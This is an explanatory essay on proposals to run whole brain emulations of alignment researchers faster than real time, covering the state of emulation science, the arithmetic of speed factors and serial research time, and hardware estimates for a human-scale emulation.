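# Fast emulated alignment researchers and the speed at which brain emulations could run

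## Emulated researchers, speed factors and research time

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to tell whether they do. It is motivated by the worry that a capable system with the wrong goals could do enormous harm. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, count unaligned systems that threaten humanity among the dangers that any morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid. The work takes trained people and time, and the systems under study keep improving in the meantime.

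One proposal for gaining more research time is to scan the brain of a trusted researcher and run it as a computer program, faster than a living brain, so that years of thinking fit into months. Such a program would be a whole brain emulation, which reproduces a particular brain's internal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Concern about AI has drawn people into the field before. Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the largest recent survey of brain emulation, wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that his first motive was to constrain the risks of advanced AI. He is less sure of that motive now because AI has advanced so fast.

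### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, though people often use the words as synonyms. The distinction follows a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions as a brain, matches the brain's outputs by whatever means. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. A model can treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold, or it can divide the neuron into compartments and track its ion channels. Nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful copy needs.

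Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary, which would reproduce her style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to specify its writer's brain.

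The case for emulating a researcher depends on this difference. People trust a colleague for her judgement on problems that nobody has met before, and a copy of only her outputs would be most likely to go wrong on those problems.

Lifelike behaviour is also weaker evidence of emulation than it seems. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The combined model walked very much like a fly. Its makers call it biologically meaningless and built it to warn that a trained layer between brain and body can supply whatever the brain model lacks.

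Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for a brain emulation in the web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. A model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other), distinguish cell types, use neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and have fine enough time resolution to capture neurons firing. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, because its accuracy is measured separately. "Whole brain" has no settled meaning; the threshold is 90% of the neurons in the original edition and 95% in the web edition.

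### How far emulation has got

No one has emulated a human or mouse brain, and Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, regards no existing model of any animal as fully accurate. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Its most advanced model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic crawling but cannot learn and does not copy any individual worm, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical 2026 memo written with extensive help from the AI model Claude. Work on the fruit fly is further along. A complete map of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons, appeared in 2024, and in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. A mouse brain has about 70 million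 neurons, and the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre containing some 120,000 of them. A human brain has 86 billion, and the largest densely mapped piece is also about a cubic millimetre, in which Zanichelli and colleagues counted only 104 fully checked neurons. Researchers have run networks of human size on supercomputers. Futurism reported in *Computer Brain* that a team at Jülich in Germany showed that a network of spiking neurons could scale to the 20 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex. Such a network cannot have any actual person's wiring, however, because no one has mapped more than about a cubic millimetre of human brain. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

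In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, which walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, pointed out that the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. The link between brain and body was new, but Eon had not released it.

*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes which parts of that model come from measurement. The map shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many contacts. A second program predicts from the images which chemical each synapse uses. Every neuron follows the same simple equation: it accumulates current, leaks some of it, and fires at a threshold. The whole brain shares one set of constants because nobody can measure them cell by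 cell. This crude model still makes testable predictions. When its sugar-sensing neurons are switched on, activity spreads over a few steps to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. When researchers activated the predicted cells in living flies, some of the predictions held and some failed.

After the September release, hobbyists made demonstrations of simulated fly brains playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations lack a full loop from sensation to movement, and that nobody has uploaded a fly.

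Two other projects use the phrase "digital twin". *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years, and notes doubts about its feasibility. *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (IT之家, December) reports that the startup Exin let an AI agent run experiments on one living mouse for three nights and build a model that predicts the mouse's responses. This work has not been peer reviewed. Both models learn to predict a brain from recordings of it, so they are simulations in the sense above, and neither brings the emulation of a particular person much closer.

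### Frozen emulations

An emulation with the right wiring could still lack the plasticity that every researcher depends on. Plasticity means the changes in synapses through which a brain learns and forms memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sorts these changes and other brain processes by timescale. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Lasting changes in their strength build up over minutes to hours, and new synapses form and old ones disappear over days to weeks. The slower the change, the more complex the molecular machinery behind it and the less biologists know about it.

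A frozen emulation leaves out long-term plasticity, so it can process information but cannot learn anything lasting. The memo's author expects its behaviour to stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. Most demonstrations to date, and most published estimates of what emulation would require, concern such models.

An alignment researcher in that condition might follow an argument and even spot the flaw in it, but an hour later she would remember neither. She could leave herself notes, but each would be new to her when she read it. She could never learn anything that takes a person months to acquire, such as a new branch of mathematics or a feel for how a certain kind of AI model misbehaves. The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues includes a scale for how long a model can go on learning, from seconds through days to years, and research needs a model at the long end of that scale.

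Adding plasticity to an emulation requires knowing its rules, which are hard to observe. The methods that resolve single synapses across a brain destroy the tissue, so they can't track how a synapse changes during learning. The rules also seem delicate. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style, while patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes from this that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably stay coherent but drift away from the original person, somewhat as long-term drug use changes people. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has a model to test it on. If the argument is right, it is a problem for the proposal, because the person's character was the reason for choosing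 an emulation.

### Speed factor and real-time factor

An emulation's speed factor is the subjective time it experiences divided by the wall-clock time that passes. At 5×, it experiences five hours for every hour on the clock.

Neuroscientists who build simulations usually report the inverse, the real-time factor. *Constructive community race* (2025), a paper on benchmarking such simulations, defines it as

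real-time factor = wall-clock time ÷ simulated time

so a lower value means a faster run. For a working emulation simulated time and subjective time are the same thing, because a brain model that has advanced by one second has lived one second. Hence

speed factor = 1 ÷ real-time factor

| Real-time factor | Speed factor | Wall-clock time for one subjective hour | Subjective time in one wall-clock year |
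|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | about 0.008× | 5 days | about 3 days |
| 1 | 1× | 1 hour | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 5× | 12 minutes | 5 years |
| 0.01 | 100× | 36 seconds | 100 years |

The top row is a real case that Schons describes, in which researchers ran a basic human-scale brain model on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. The other rows show calculated values rather than real runs.

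The terms for simulation speed in this literature can confuse newcomers. *Closed loop interactions between spiking neural network and robotic simulators* (2016) defines the real-time factor as simulated time over wall-clock time, the inverse of the definition used elsewhere, so a factor of 5 in that paper means five times faster than real time rather than five times slower. "Speedup" compares the wall-clock time of a job run serially with that of the same job spread over many processors, so a simulation with a speedup of 50 may still run far slower than a brain. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) use "sub-realtime" to mean that the run took less time than the biology it covers, so it was faster than real time. They want this speed for reasons unrelated to AI. Learning and development extend over hours and days, and few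 laboratories want to wait that long for each run.

Speed factors also depend on which steps are timed. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) times the simulation but generally leaves out copying the neurons' spikes to the host computer, which is standard practice in comparing accelerators. An emulated researcher has to read and write all day, so a measure of her speed should include the time taken to move data in and out. Published real-time factors may therefore overstate how fast she could work.

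### Researcher-years and serial time

The amount of research an emulation project yields depends on the emulations' speed, the number of copies, and the window, meaning the wall-clock time between the first working emulations and the moment when someone needs their results.

A researcher-year is one year of one researcher's subjective time, summed over all copies. If N copies run at speed factor s through a window of T years, then

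total work = N × s × T researcher-years

A living researcher fits the same formula with N = 1 and s = 1 and contributes one researcher-year per year. A researcher-year includes nights and weekends for both living and emulated researchers.

Serial time is the length of one unbroken line of thought, again in subjective time:

serial time = s × T years

N does not appear in it, because a second copy starts a second line of thought without changing the length of the first.

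Take a window of one year and three ways of filling it:

| Copies (N) | Speed factor (s) | Total work | Serial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1× | 100 researcher-years | 1 year |
| 20 | 5× | 100 researcher-years | 5 years |
| 1 | 100× | 100 researcher-years | 100 years |

By the first measure, these projects are equal. They differ on a problem with three steps that each take a year of thought and must be done in order. The hundred copies at ordinary speed finish only the first step by the end of the one-year window, because the extra copies can't start the second step early. The single copy at 100× finishes all three in about eleven days. On a hundred unrelated problems that each take a year, both projects finish at the end of the year. On this arithmetic, the fast copy never finishes later than the hundred, but it would experience an hour's wait for a living colleague's answer as about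 four days.

Rearranging the second formula gives the speed a task requires. Ten years of serial thought requires a speed of 5× to fit into two years, or 20× to fit into six months. A project can increase its total work with either more copies or higher speed, but only higher speed or a longer window adds serial time, so no number of slower copies can replace the required speed.

Both formulas assume that the emulation can learn. A frozen emulation, which can't, loses its train of thought after minutes, whatever the values of s and T, and the operators have to restart it from the scan. If each run stayed coherent for ten minutes, a researcher-year would take about 52,600 separate runs, each lasting six seconds of real time at 100×.

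## What the proposals ask for, and how much speed each needs

The speed an emulation needs depends on what its operators want it to do and how long they have. People who have proposed emulation as a safety measure had several jobs in mind, from designing safe AI to policing unsafe AI, and most of them never gave a figure for the speed.

### Salamon and Shulman's head start

One of the fullest versions is Anna Salamon's 2011 talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon asked whether the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here an AI system that can do most human cognitive work) would go better if emulations came first. She expected the period with emulations but no AGI to be short, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it sooner. The hope was that people could use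 that period to prepare for AGI.

Salamon's only speed figures come from an argument about arms races. A developer who fears that a rival will catch up has a reason to skimp on safety. She compared this with the atomic bomb, where the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If the leading developer got emulations first, and had enough hardware to run them a hundred or a thousand times faster than people, a four-year lead would become four thousand years in which to design careful safety measures. That total uses the higher speed; at 100×, the same lead gives 400 years. Salamon assumes a lot of hardware but does not derive either speed from any particular hardware, and she does not estimate how many years the safety work would take.

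Her other mechanisms depend less on speed, and some, including those described here, would work even at 1×. People already know a good deal about human psychology. In Salamon's abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* developers use this knowledge to prepare before the first emulation exists, by choosing whom to scan and by designing institutions that give emulations good reasons to behave well. In the talk she added that developers could try an emulation in a narrow role, restart it from a saved copy and try again, which no employer can do with a living person. She conceded that moral objections might rule this out.

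Many copies of fast emulations could also monitor later AI systems that are less like people. Their speed would help, because computers seem slower to a faster mind. For an emulation at 100×, an AI experiment that takes a day lasts a hundred subjective days, which leaves plenty of time to notice trouble. Salamon illustrated the point with Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The joke relies on computers improving while people keep thinking at the same speed. Emulations would speed up along with computers, so the gap between the two would stop widening.

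Salamon also argues in the abstract that fast emulations would supply a lot of thinking for each unit of computing power, which would give developers a reason to replace brute-force methods that need a lot of hardware with deep theoretical understanding. The same ratio would also mean a long subjective wait for every experimental result, a drawback Salamon does not mention.

The talk also lists some social advantages. Emulations would not have to age, and they would already have lived through one radical technological change, so they might take the long view and treat further risks seriously. Copies of one person might cooperate more easily. Emulations could also try to enhance their own minds, though Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

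She was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation requires hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these would also help people building brain-like AI.

### Bostrom's fast minds and Turchin's police

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used much larger numbers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His simplest example of "speed superintelligence" is an emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. The arithmetic is about right, since a five-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed is equivalent to almost six years, and an eight-hour day at a million times to about 900 years.

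These speeds illustrate a concept. Bostrom does not derive them from hardware in the passage, sets the emulation no alignment problem to solve and assumes no window. He does describe what such a mind would see of the outside world. A friend drops a teacup, and it drifts towards the carpet for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. (A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, so a little over an hour would be nearer the mark.)

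Bostrom also objected to emulation as a safety measure because having an emulation may not stop anyone from building a non-human superintelligence later, and the emulation research may even supply insights and tools for doing so. Alexey Turchin responds in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, an undated working draft with references up to 2018, by proposing that the emulation be used to prevent anyone from building one.

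Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so someone has to prevent its creation. He borrows the idea of an "AI Nanny", a limited AI that watches over the world, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and proposes a human upload for this role. He contrasts this with Salamon and Shulman's scheme, in which uploads work as researchers. His candidate would train for years in science and moral philosophy, be comfortable with having many copies, and agree to die in the scanning. After testing, the upload would run as the first and only AI. Turchin would prefer a council of different minds but thinks one person might be enough, working in many copies and on an accelerated timeline.

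The draft gives the example of an upload running 1,000 times faster. Turchin expects its performance to rise by only about log(1000). He does not specify the base, but the result is 3 in base 10 and about 10 in base 2, both far smaller than the speedup. He cites his own earlier manuscript for the estimate and gives no derivation. A small gain suits his purposes because he wants an AI whose abilities grow slowly enough for people to follow.

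Turchin doesn't say how long the window would be. The upload has to be in place before anybody builds a superintelligence, and since he thinks brain scanning lags far behind the rest of AI, he ends by asking how to gain time. One of his suggestions is to skip the scan and train a functional model until it behaves like a person. That would be a simulation of a person rather than an emulation, and it would have the same weakness on unfamiliar problems as other simulations.

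### davidad's plan to run researchers faster

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop whose theme was keeping up with AI. Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, asked whether emulation would let humanity keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has set up several AI risk organisations, doubted it, arguing that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars. The summary does not give a speed for the emulations.

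Four years later many people expected AGI sooner, and the idea came back with more urgency. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a meeting of thirty researchers near Oxford. Its organisers hoped that emulation could provide software intelligence aligned with humans because it derives from human brains, and the report suggests that emulations might help solve the alignment problem. It gives no speed factor, but it does state the conditions: AGI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to make emulation arrive much sooner, and the hurry must not create other risks.

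One of the speakers was David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who spoke about what uploading would look like if AI were ten years away. He said his plan was the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, or even sooner, given unlimited funding. He later discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host who writes as jacobjacob, in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023).

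The host presented uploading as a third way to make the future go well, besides the two apparent options of slowing down AI in general or making alignment research progress faster relative to it. Uploading would "simply" run alignment researchers faster, without making them more productive. He compared this with Superalignment, OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment scientist, in which software would also do the research. He thought an upload that began as a human plausibly comes with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model does, but others dispute this.

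The plan is about how to make an upload. Dalrymple begins by arguing that a scan can ignore most of the material inside a cell. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to diffuse much further than the gap at a synapse. Anything else that matters at that speed must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across membranes. The scan must still capture more than the shapes of the membranes, because the proteins embedded in them determine how a neuron responds, and what a person has learned may lie in the density of those proteins at each synapse. Dalrymple was about 70% confident that these proteins would be a blocker.

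To see the proteins, technicians would swell the preserved tissue to 11 times its size in each direction and attach fluorescent tags. Researchers could test this approach on organoids, which are small lumps of living human brain tissue. They could record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording.

During the dialogue, Dalrymple estimated what it would take to image a brain and spinal cord. Their 1,400 cubic centimetres of tissue would swell to about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the imaging would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds. To finish in ten years, the project would need some 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000 each come to $120 billion. If the size and shape of a synapse predict its proteins, X-rays from particle accelerators could do the imaging instead,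 with 300 beamlines costing about $3 billion in total.

None of these numbers is an estimate of how fast the finished upload would run, and neither Dalrymple nor the others in the dialogue give a speed factor. The closest thing to a requirement is one reader's guess, in the comments below the dialogue, that a community of researchers could solve alignment given a hundred years. Another reader disagrees. Dalrymple also commented that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to form memories, and that he was not pursuing uploading.

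His dates matter more than the missing speed factor. The host summarised the full project as taking 15 years and about $500 billion. If work had begun in 2023 and dangerous AI arrived ten years later, the first upload would come five years too late to help, however fast it ran.

### Statements from 2026

Eon Systems, the startup that connected a fly brain model to a virtual body, promises speed but doesn't say how much. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026) wrote that a successful human upload could "run faster than real time and keep up with AI", and would be aligned because it would keep the person's own values, memories and moral intuitions. He added that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but that compares single components and doesn't show that a simulated brain would run a billion times faster than a living one. Andregg wants uploading to let people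 flourish alongside superintelligence, rather than to supply alignment researchers, and that goal has no deadline after which the work is useless. He acknowledged that his fly model can't form long-term memories.

According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most common proposal is to copy trusted individuals and run them at "digital speeds" during a critical period around the arrival of AGI. The memo also considers augmenting an emulation step by step into an aligned superintelligence, and keeping one as a working specimen of human values for alignment researchers to study. The specimen would need the least speed, unless the researchers wanted to know what it would conclude after decades of reflection.

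The memo is sceptical of all three, partly because of the window. It expects AGI to come before human emulation. Emulation would then take at least another year or so, even with superintelligent help. The best case for emulation is therefore a world that recognises the danger and halts further AI development with a global moratorium. The window would then last from when the first emulations were ready until the moratorium ended.

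### The required speed

Solved for speed, the formula for serial time gives, for R years of serial research and a window of T years,

s = R ÷ T

| Serial research needed (R) | Window of 1 year | Window of 5 years | Window of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10× | 2× | 0.5× |
| 100 years | 100× | 20× | 5× |
| 1,000 years | 1,000× | 200× | 50× |

The entries span more than three orders of magnitude. The top right entry requires only half human speed, so a living researcher could also do the work in the 20 years allowed. The bottom left entry requires the higher of Salamon's two speeds. The reader's guess of a hundred years implies a speed between 5× and 100×, depending on the deadline.

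If a moratorium might collapse, the length of the window is uncertain. The memo models this simply, by assuming that emulations take 12 months to build and that the moratorium has the same chance of collapsing each month. It uses the model to value earlier investment, which it finds matters most when the monthly chance is about one in twelve. That rate is used here as an illustration, not a forecast. It gives the moratorium a 37% chance of lasting until the emulations are ready. If it does last, it has an even chance of holding for another 8.3 months and a 90% chance of holding for another 1.3 months. A project that still needs ten years of serial research would then need a speed of 14× for an even chance of finishing and 95× for a 90% chance. A project that needs a hundred years would need 144× for an even chance and about 950× for a 90% chance.

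Salamon and Turchin both want an emulation to pass tests before anyone relies on it, which shortens the window further. If the tests take V years of wall-clock time, the formula becomes s = R ÷ (T − V), so six months of tests in a one-year window double the required speed.

All of this treats the end of the window as fixed, whatever the emulations do. Salamon's own remark that emulated researchers would design AGI sooner gives a reason to doubt that. Suppose that dangerous AI is D years of research away at ordinary speed. If the people building it run at speed b, it arrives after D ÷ b years, and safety researchers running at speed s have lived through

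s × D ÷ b years

by then. Take D as ten years. Safety researchers at 100×, with builders at ordinary speed, get a thousand years. If the builders run at 100× too, the safety researchers get ten, exactly what living people would have had with no emulations at all. This is a worst case, since builders also need hardware and experiments, which do not speed up with their thinking. Still, a head start of four thousand years requires the leader's rivals, and its own AGI developers, to stay slow.

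### Work for fast emulations and work for many copies

R in the formula counts only the research that must happen in sequence, where extra copies don't help. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, grants that a group still has the advantage of more varied knowledge and approaches, although a single fast system could also vary its approach over time.

Most research mixes sequential work with work that copies can share. Suppose a project takes W researcher-years in total, its longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes R years at human speed, and it has to finish within T years. The emulations must then run at R ÷ T times human speed or faster, and at that minimum speed the project needs W ÷ R copies. For example, a programme of 100 researcher-years with a ten-year chain would need ten copies, running at 2× to finish in five years or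 at 10× to finish in one. None of the proposals estimates the length of this chain for alignment research, although the speed they need depends on it.

| Use | Speed factor stated | Window assumed | What the work needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing safety measures during a lead (Salamon) | 100× to 1,000× | A lead of about four years | Serial time |
| Replacing brute force with theory (Salamon) | None ("high" speeds) | None given | Serial time |
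| Monitoring later AI systems (Salamon) | None ("high" speeds) | None given | Mostly copies, with speed for urgent decisions |
| Policing AI development (Turchin) | 1,000×, as an example | Before superintelligence, no length given | Mostly copies at 1× |
| Running alignment researchers faster (*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*) | None | Uploads before 2040, no end given | Serial time |
| Helping to solve alignment (Foresight Institute) | None | AGI not too soon | Either, depending on the problem |
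| Keeping up with AI (Andregg) | None ("faster than real time") | Open-ended | Speed set by the AI's pace |
| Scaling up trusted people (*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*) | None ("digital speeds") | A critical period around AGI | Copies for routine judgement, serial time for research |

The last column is a judgement about each kind of work, since few of the authors separate speed from copying. Policing is the clearest case for copies. A thousand officers at ordinary speed can watch a thousand data centres, while one officer at 1,000× could at best do the same by switching quickly between them. By Turchin's logarithm, a thousandfold speedup makes a mind only three or ten times better at its job. If that is right, the operators should use their hardware to run copies instead.

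Monitoring is harder to divide among copies. Copies running at 1× can split up the reading of an AI system's records, as long as each portion makes sense without the rest, but a decision to intervene can't be split that way. If the decision takes a minute of thought and must be made within a second, the emulation needs to run at 60×, by the same formula with seconds in place of years.

Long serial work also conflicts with some other advantages the proposals claim. Salamon mentions that an emulation could save a copy of itself at a moment of peak productivity and go back to it later. Going back erases everything learned since, which would ruin the work of a mathematician halfway through a proof, though it would do no harm to an officer on a routine shift. Testing is also harder. An operator who wants a hundred years of thought from one mind has to know that it will stay sound that long. The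 direct way to find out is to run such a mind for a hundred years, which at the required speed takes up the whole window. A project could instead use a relay of emulations that hand over their results in writing, as generations of scientists do. Each would have to stay sound only for the length of a career, but would still have to run at the full speed in the table.

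## How fast a human-scale emulation could run on real hardware

No network of human size has yet run anywhere near real time. Completed runs show how large the gap is and what takes the most time, which helps in judging estimates of what future hardware could do.

### Measured speeds

The run that Schons described as 120 times slower than real time was the slowest of three reported in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022). They simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation slows down when neurons fire more often, because the machine has more spikes to deliver. One simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 times and 119 seconds at 30 times. Neurons in the cortex average roughly one to five spikes a second, so the 65-second result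 is the best guide of the three to a working brain. At that speed a subjective hour takes 2.7 days.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), from the same project, lists older runs for comparison.

| Neurons | Network model | Hardware | Wall-clock seconds per simulated second | Speed factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | Simple and uniform | Older supercomputer | 33.6 | 0.03× | *Digital Twin Brain* |
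| 58 million | Simple and uniform | Older supercomputer | 65 | 0.015× | *Digital Twin Brain* |
| 1.86 billion | Simple and uniform | K computer | about 2,482 | 0.0004× | *Digital Twin Brain* |
| 86 billion, firing at 7 Hz | Point neurons, wiring estimated from brain scans | 14,012 GPUs | 65 | 0.015× | Lu and colleagues |
| 86 billion, firing at 15 Hz | Same | Same | 78.8 | 0.013× | Lu and colleagues |
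| 86 billion, firing at 30 Hz | Same | Same | 118.8 | 0.008× | Lu and colleagues |

In the three older runs, the speed factor falls about 74-fold as the network grows 116-fold. This trend is rough because the runs used different machines and software, and the newest run doesn't follow it. That run had 46 times as many neurons as the K computer's network and ran 38 times faster. At the small end, Kurth and colleagues ran a single network of natural density faster than real time.

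A cleaner test of the effect of size keeps the software and the chips the same. Lu and colleagues gave each GPU 15 million neurons and raised the number of GPUs from 20 to 1,000. The run time rose because each spike had to go to more GPUs, so the machine sent more duplicate messages. It also rose because every GPU waits at the end of each step for the slowest one, and the slowest one tends to be slower when there are more GPUs.

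The human-sized network is also much simpler than a brain. All its neurons are point neurons of one kind, and it has no synaptic delays and cannot learn. Its wiring is based on statistics from scans of one team member, so it doesn't contain any actual person's synapses. In their commentary on the work, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that it captures roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses. The true share is uncertain because the brain's total is not well known. Their own rough count is a quadrillion synapses, while other estimates put it at 170 trillion. The team also timed only the last 0.8 seconds of a four-second run to measure the network's speed.

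Little of the 65 seconds was spent on unavoidable work. The machine had 224 terabytes of GPU memory, which allows at most 4.7 bytes per synapse. At 7 spikes a second, reading each synapse once for every spike that reaches it means moving about 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes) per simulated second. The GPUs could together read that much from memory in about 0.14 seconds if they ran at full rate. Nearly all the time was therefore spent on scattered memory access, sending spikes and waiting. Lu and colleagues also name communication and memory access as the main bottlenecks. Their simulator already places strongly connected neurons on the same GPU and relays messages between groups of GPUs through a bridge to reduce network congestion.

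Lower firing rates would not speed up the emulation much. A linear extrapolation from the run times at 15 Hz and 7 Hz gives about 55 seconds per simulated second at 1 Hz, so most of the run time would remain even if neurons rarely fired.

More detailed neurons need far more hardware. *CerebroSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer, also describes a recent simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku. That simulation ran 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 computing nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. The human-sized run had about six million point neurons per GPU. This comparison overstates how much extra hardware the detail requires, because a team that wants speed puts fewer neurons on each node. Still, at 62 neurons per node, a human brain would take 1.4 billion nodes.

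### Compute and memory for one emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain in real time requires 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second. Emulating a mouse brain requires about a thousandth of each. They see memory capacity and the links between processors as the main bottlenecks, ahead of arithmetic.

The sceptical 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition derives a speed from these figures. Its author says the ideas are their own, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, and the full hardware accounting is in one of them, so that accounting is worth checking line by line.

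The memo uses the more detailed of the survey's two reference models. Each neuron has five compartments, and in each one the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes. The timestep is 0.1 milliseconds, so everything updates 10,000 times per simulated second:

neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million operations per second = 3.0 × 10¹⁷

synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 operations per second = 1.4 × 10¹⁹

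An Nvidia H100 chip performs 6.7 × 10¹³ such operations per second, so the arithmetic alone would require 209,000 chips. (The chip's tensor cores are much faster, but they multiply dense matrices, which is of no use for sparse wiring.) Moving the data would require even more chips, because reading 16 bytes for each synapse at every step takes 27 million terabytes per second, and an H100 can read only 3 terabytes per second.

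Nearly all of this computation is wasted, because no spike has arrived in more than 99.9% of the updates. An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations, so at one spike a second it replaces 80,000 operations per synapse each second with 100, an 800-fold reduction. The memo estimates only a 10- to 50-fold reduction for the whole simulation, because the neurons still need an update at every step and GPUs handle scattered events badly. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers gives another factor of two.

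After these savings, memory determines how many H100s are needed. An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but the machine must still store it. Long-term plasticity, which the survey's models leave out, roughly doubles the data per synapse. The total is about 3.5 petabytes, which would fill 44,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The memo's central figure of 20,000 is lower because the memo assumes operators delete the weakest synapses until about 2 petabytes remain. The memo's full range is 10,000 to 40,000.

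Nobody has tested that kind of pruning on a biophysical brain simulation. A researcher's most recent learning might well be stored in weak synapses, and pruning would then remove part of what made her worth scanning. The same method would also give a fleet about six times larger if it used Wang and Aimone's count of a quadrillion synapses.

### The timestep calculation

A simulation has to take its steps in order. At N times real time, each step of 0.1 milliseconds must finish within

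100 ÷ N microseconds

so a run at 1× has 100 microseconds per step, a run at 5× has 20 and a run at 10× has 10.

With 20,000 chips, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes 345 operations per step, so a chip must perform about 1.5 billion operations per step for its neurons. An H100 performs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so this takes about 11 microseconds. Running at 5× real time allows about 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication. At 10×, only about 10 microseconds are available, less than the neurons alone require. The memo concludes that emulations could plausibly reach about 5×.

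This figure depends on each chip working at its theoretical peak, which real programs seldom approach. At half the peak rate, the neurons take 23 microseconds, which is too slow to reach 5×. Using 32-bit numbers has the same effect. The 11-microsecond figure assumes 16 bits throughout, but the memo's own appendix says that voltages close to the firing threshold need more than 16.

Memory traffic is a more serious problem. By the memo's figures, each spike that reaches a synapse requires 64 bytes of memory reads and writes. If each of the roughly 97 trillion synapses left after pruning receives one spike per simulated second, they produce 6.2 petabytes of traffic in that time. The fleet could move 60 petabytes a second at full rate, but the memo's estimate is that scattered access would achieve only 10 to 30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. That is enough to run the emulation at 1×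 to 3× real time, or 0.3× to 1× if neurons fire three times a second. The memo's claim that memory bandwidth is not a constraint is therefore roughly right at 1× but wrong at 5×.

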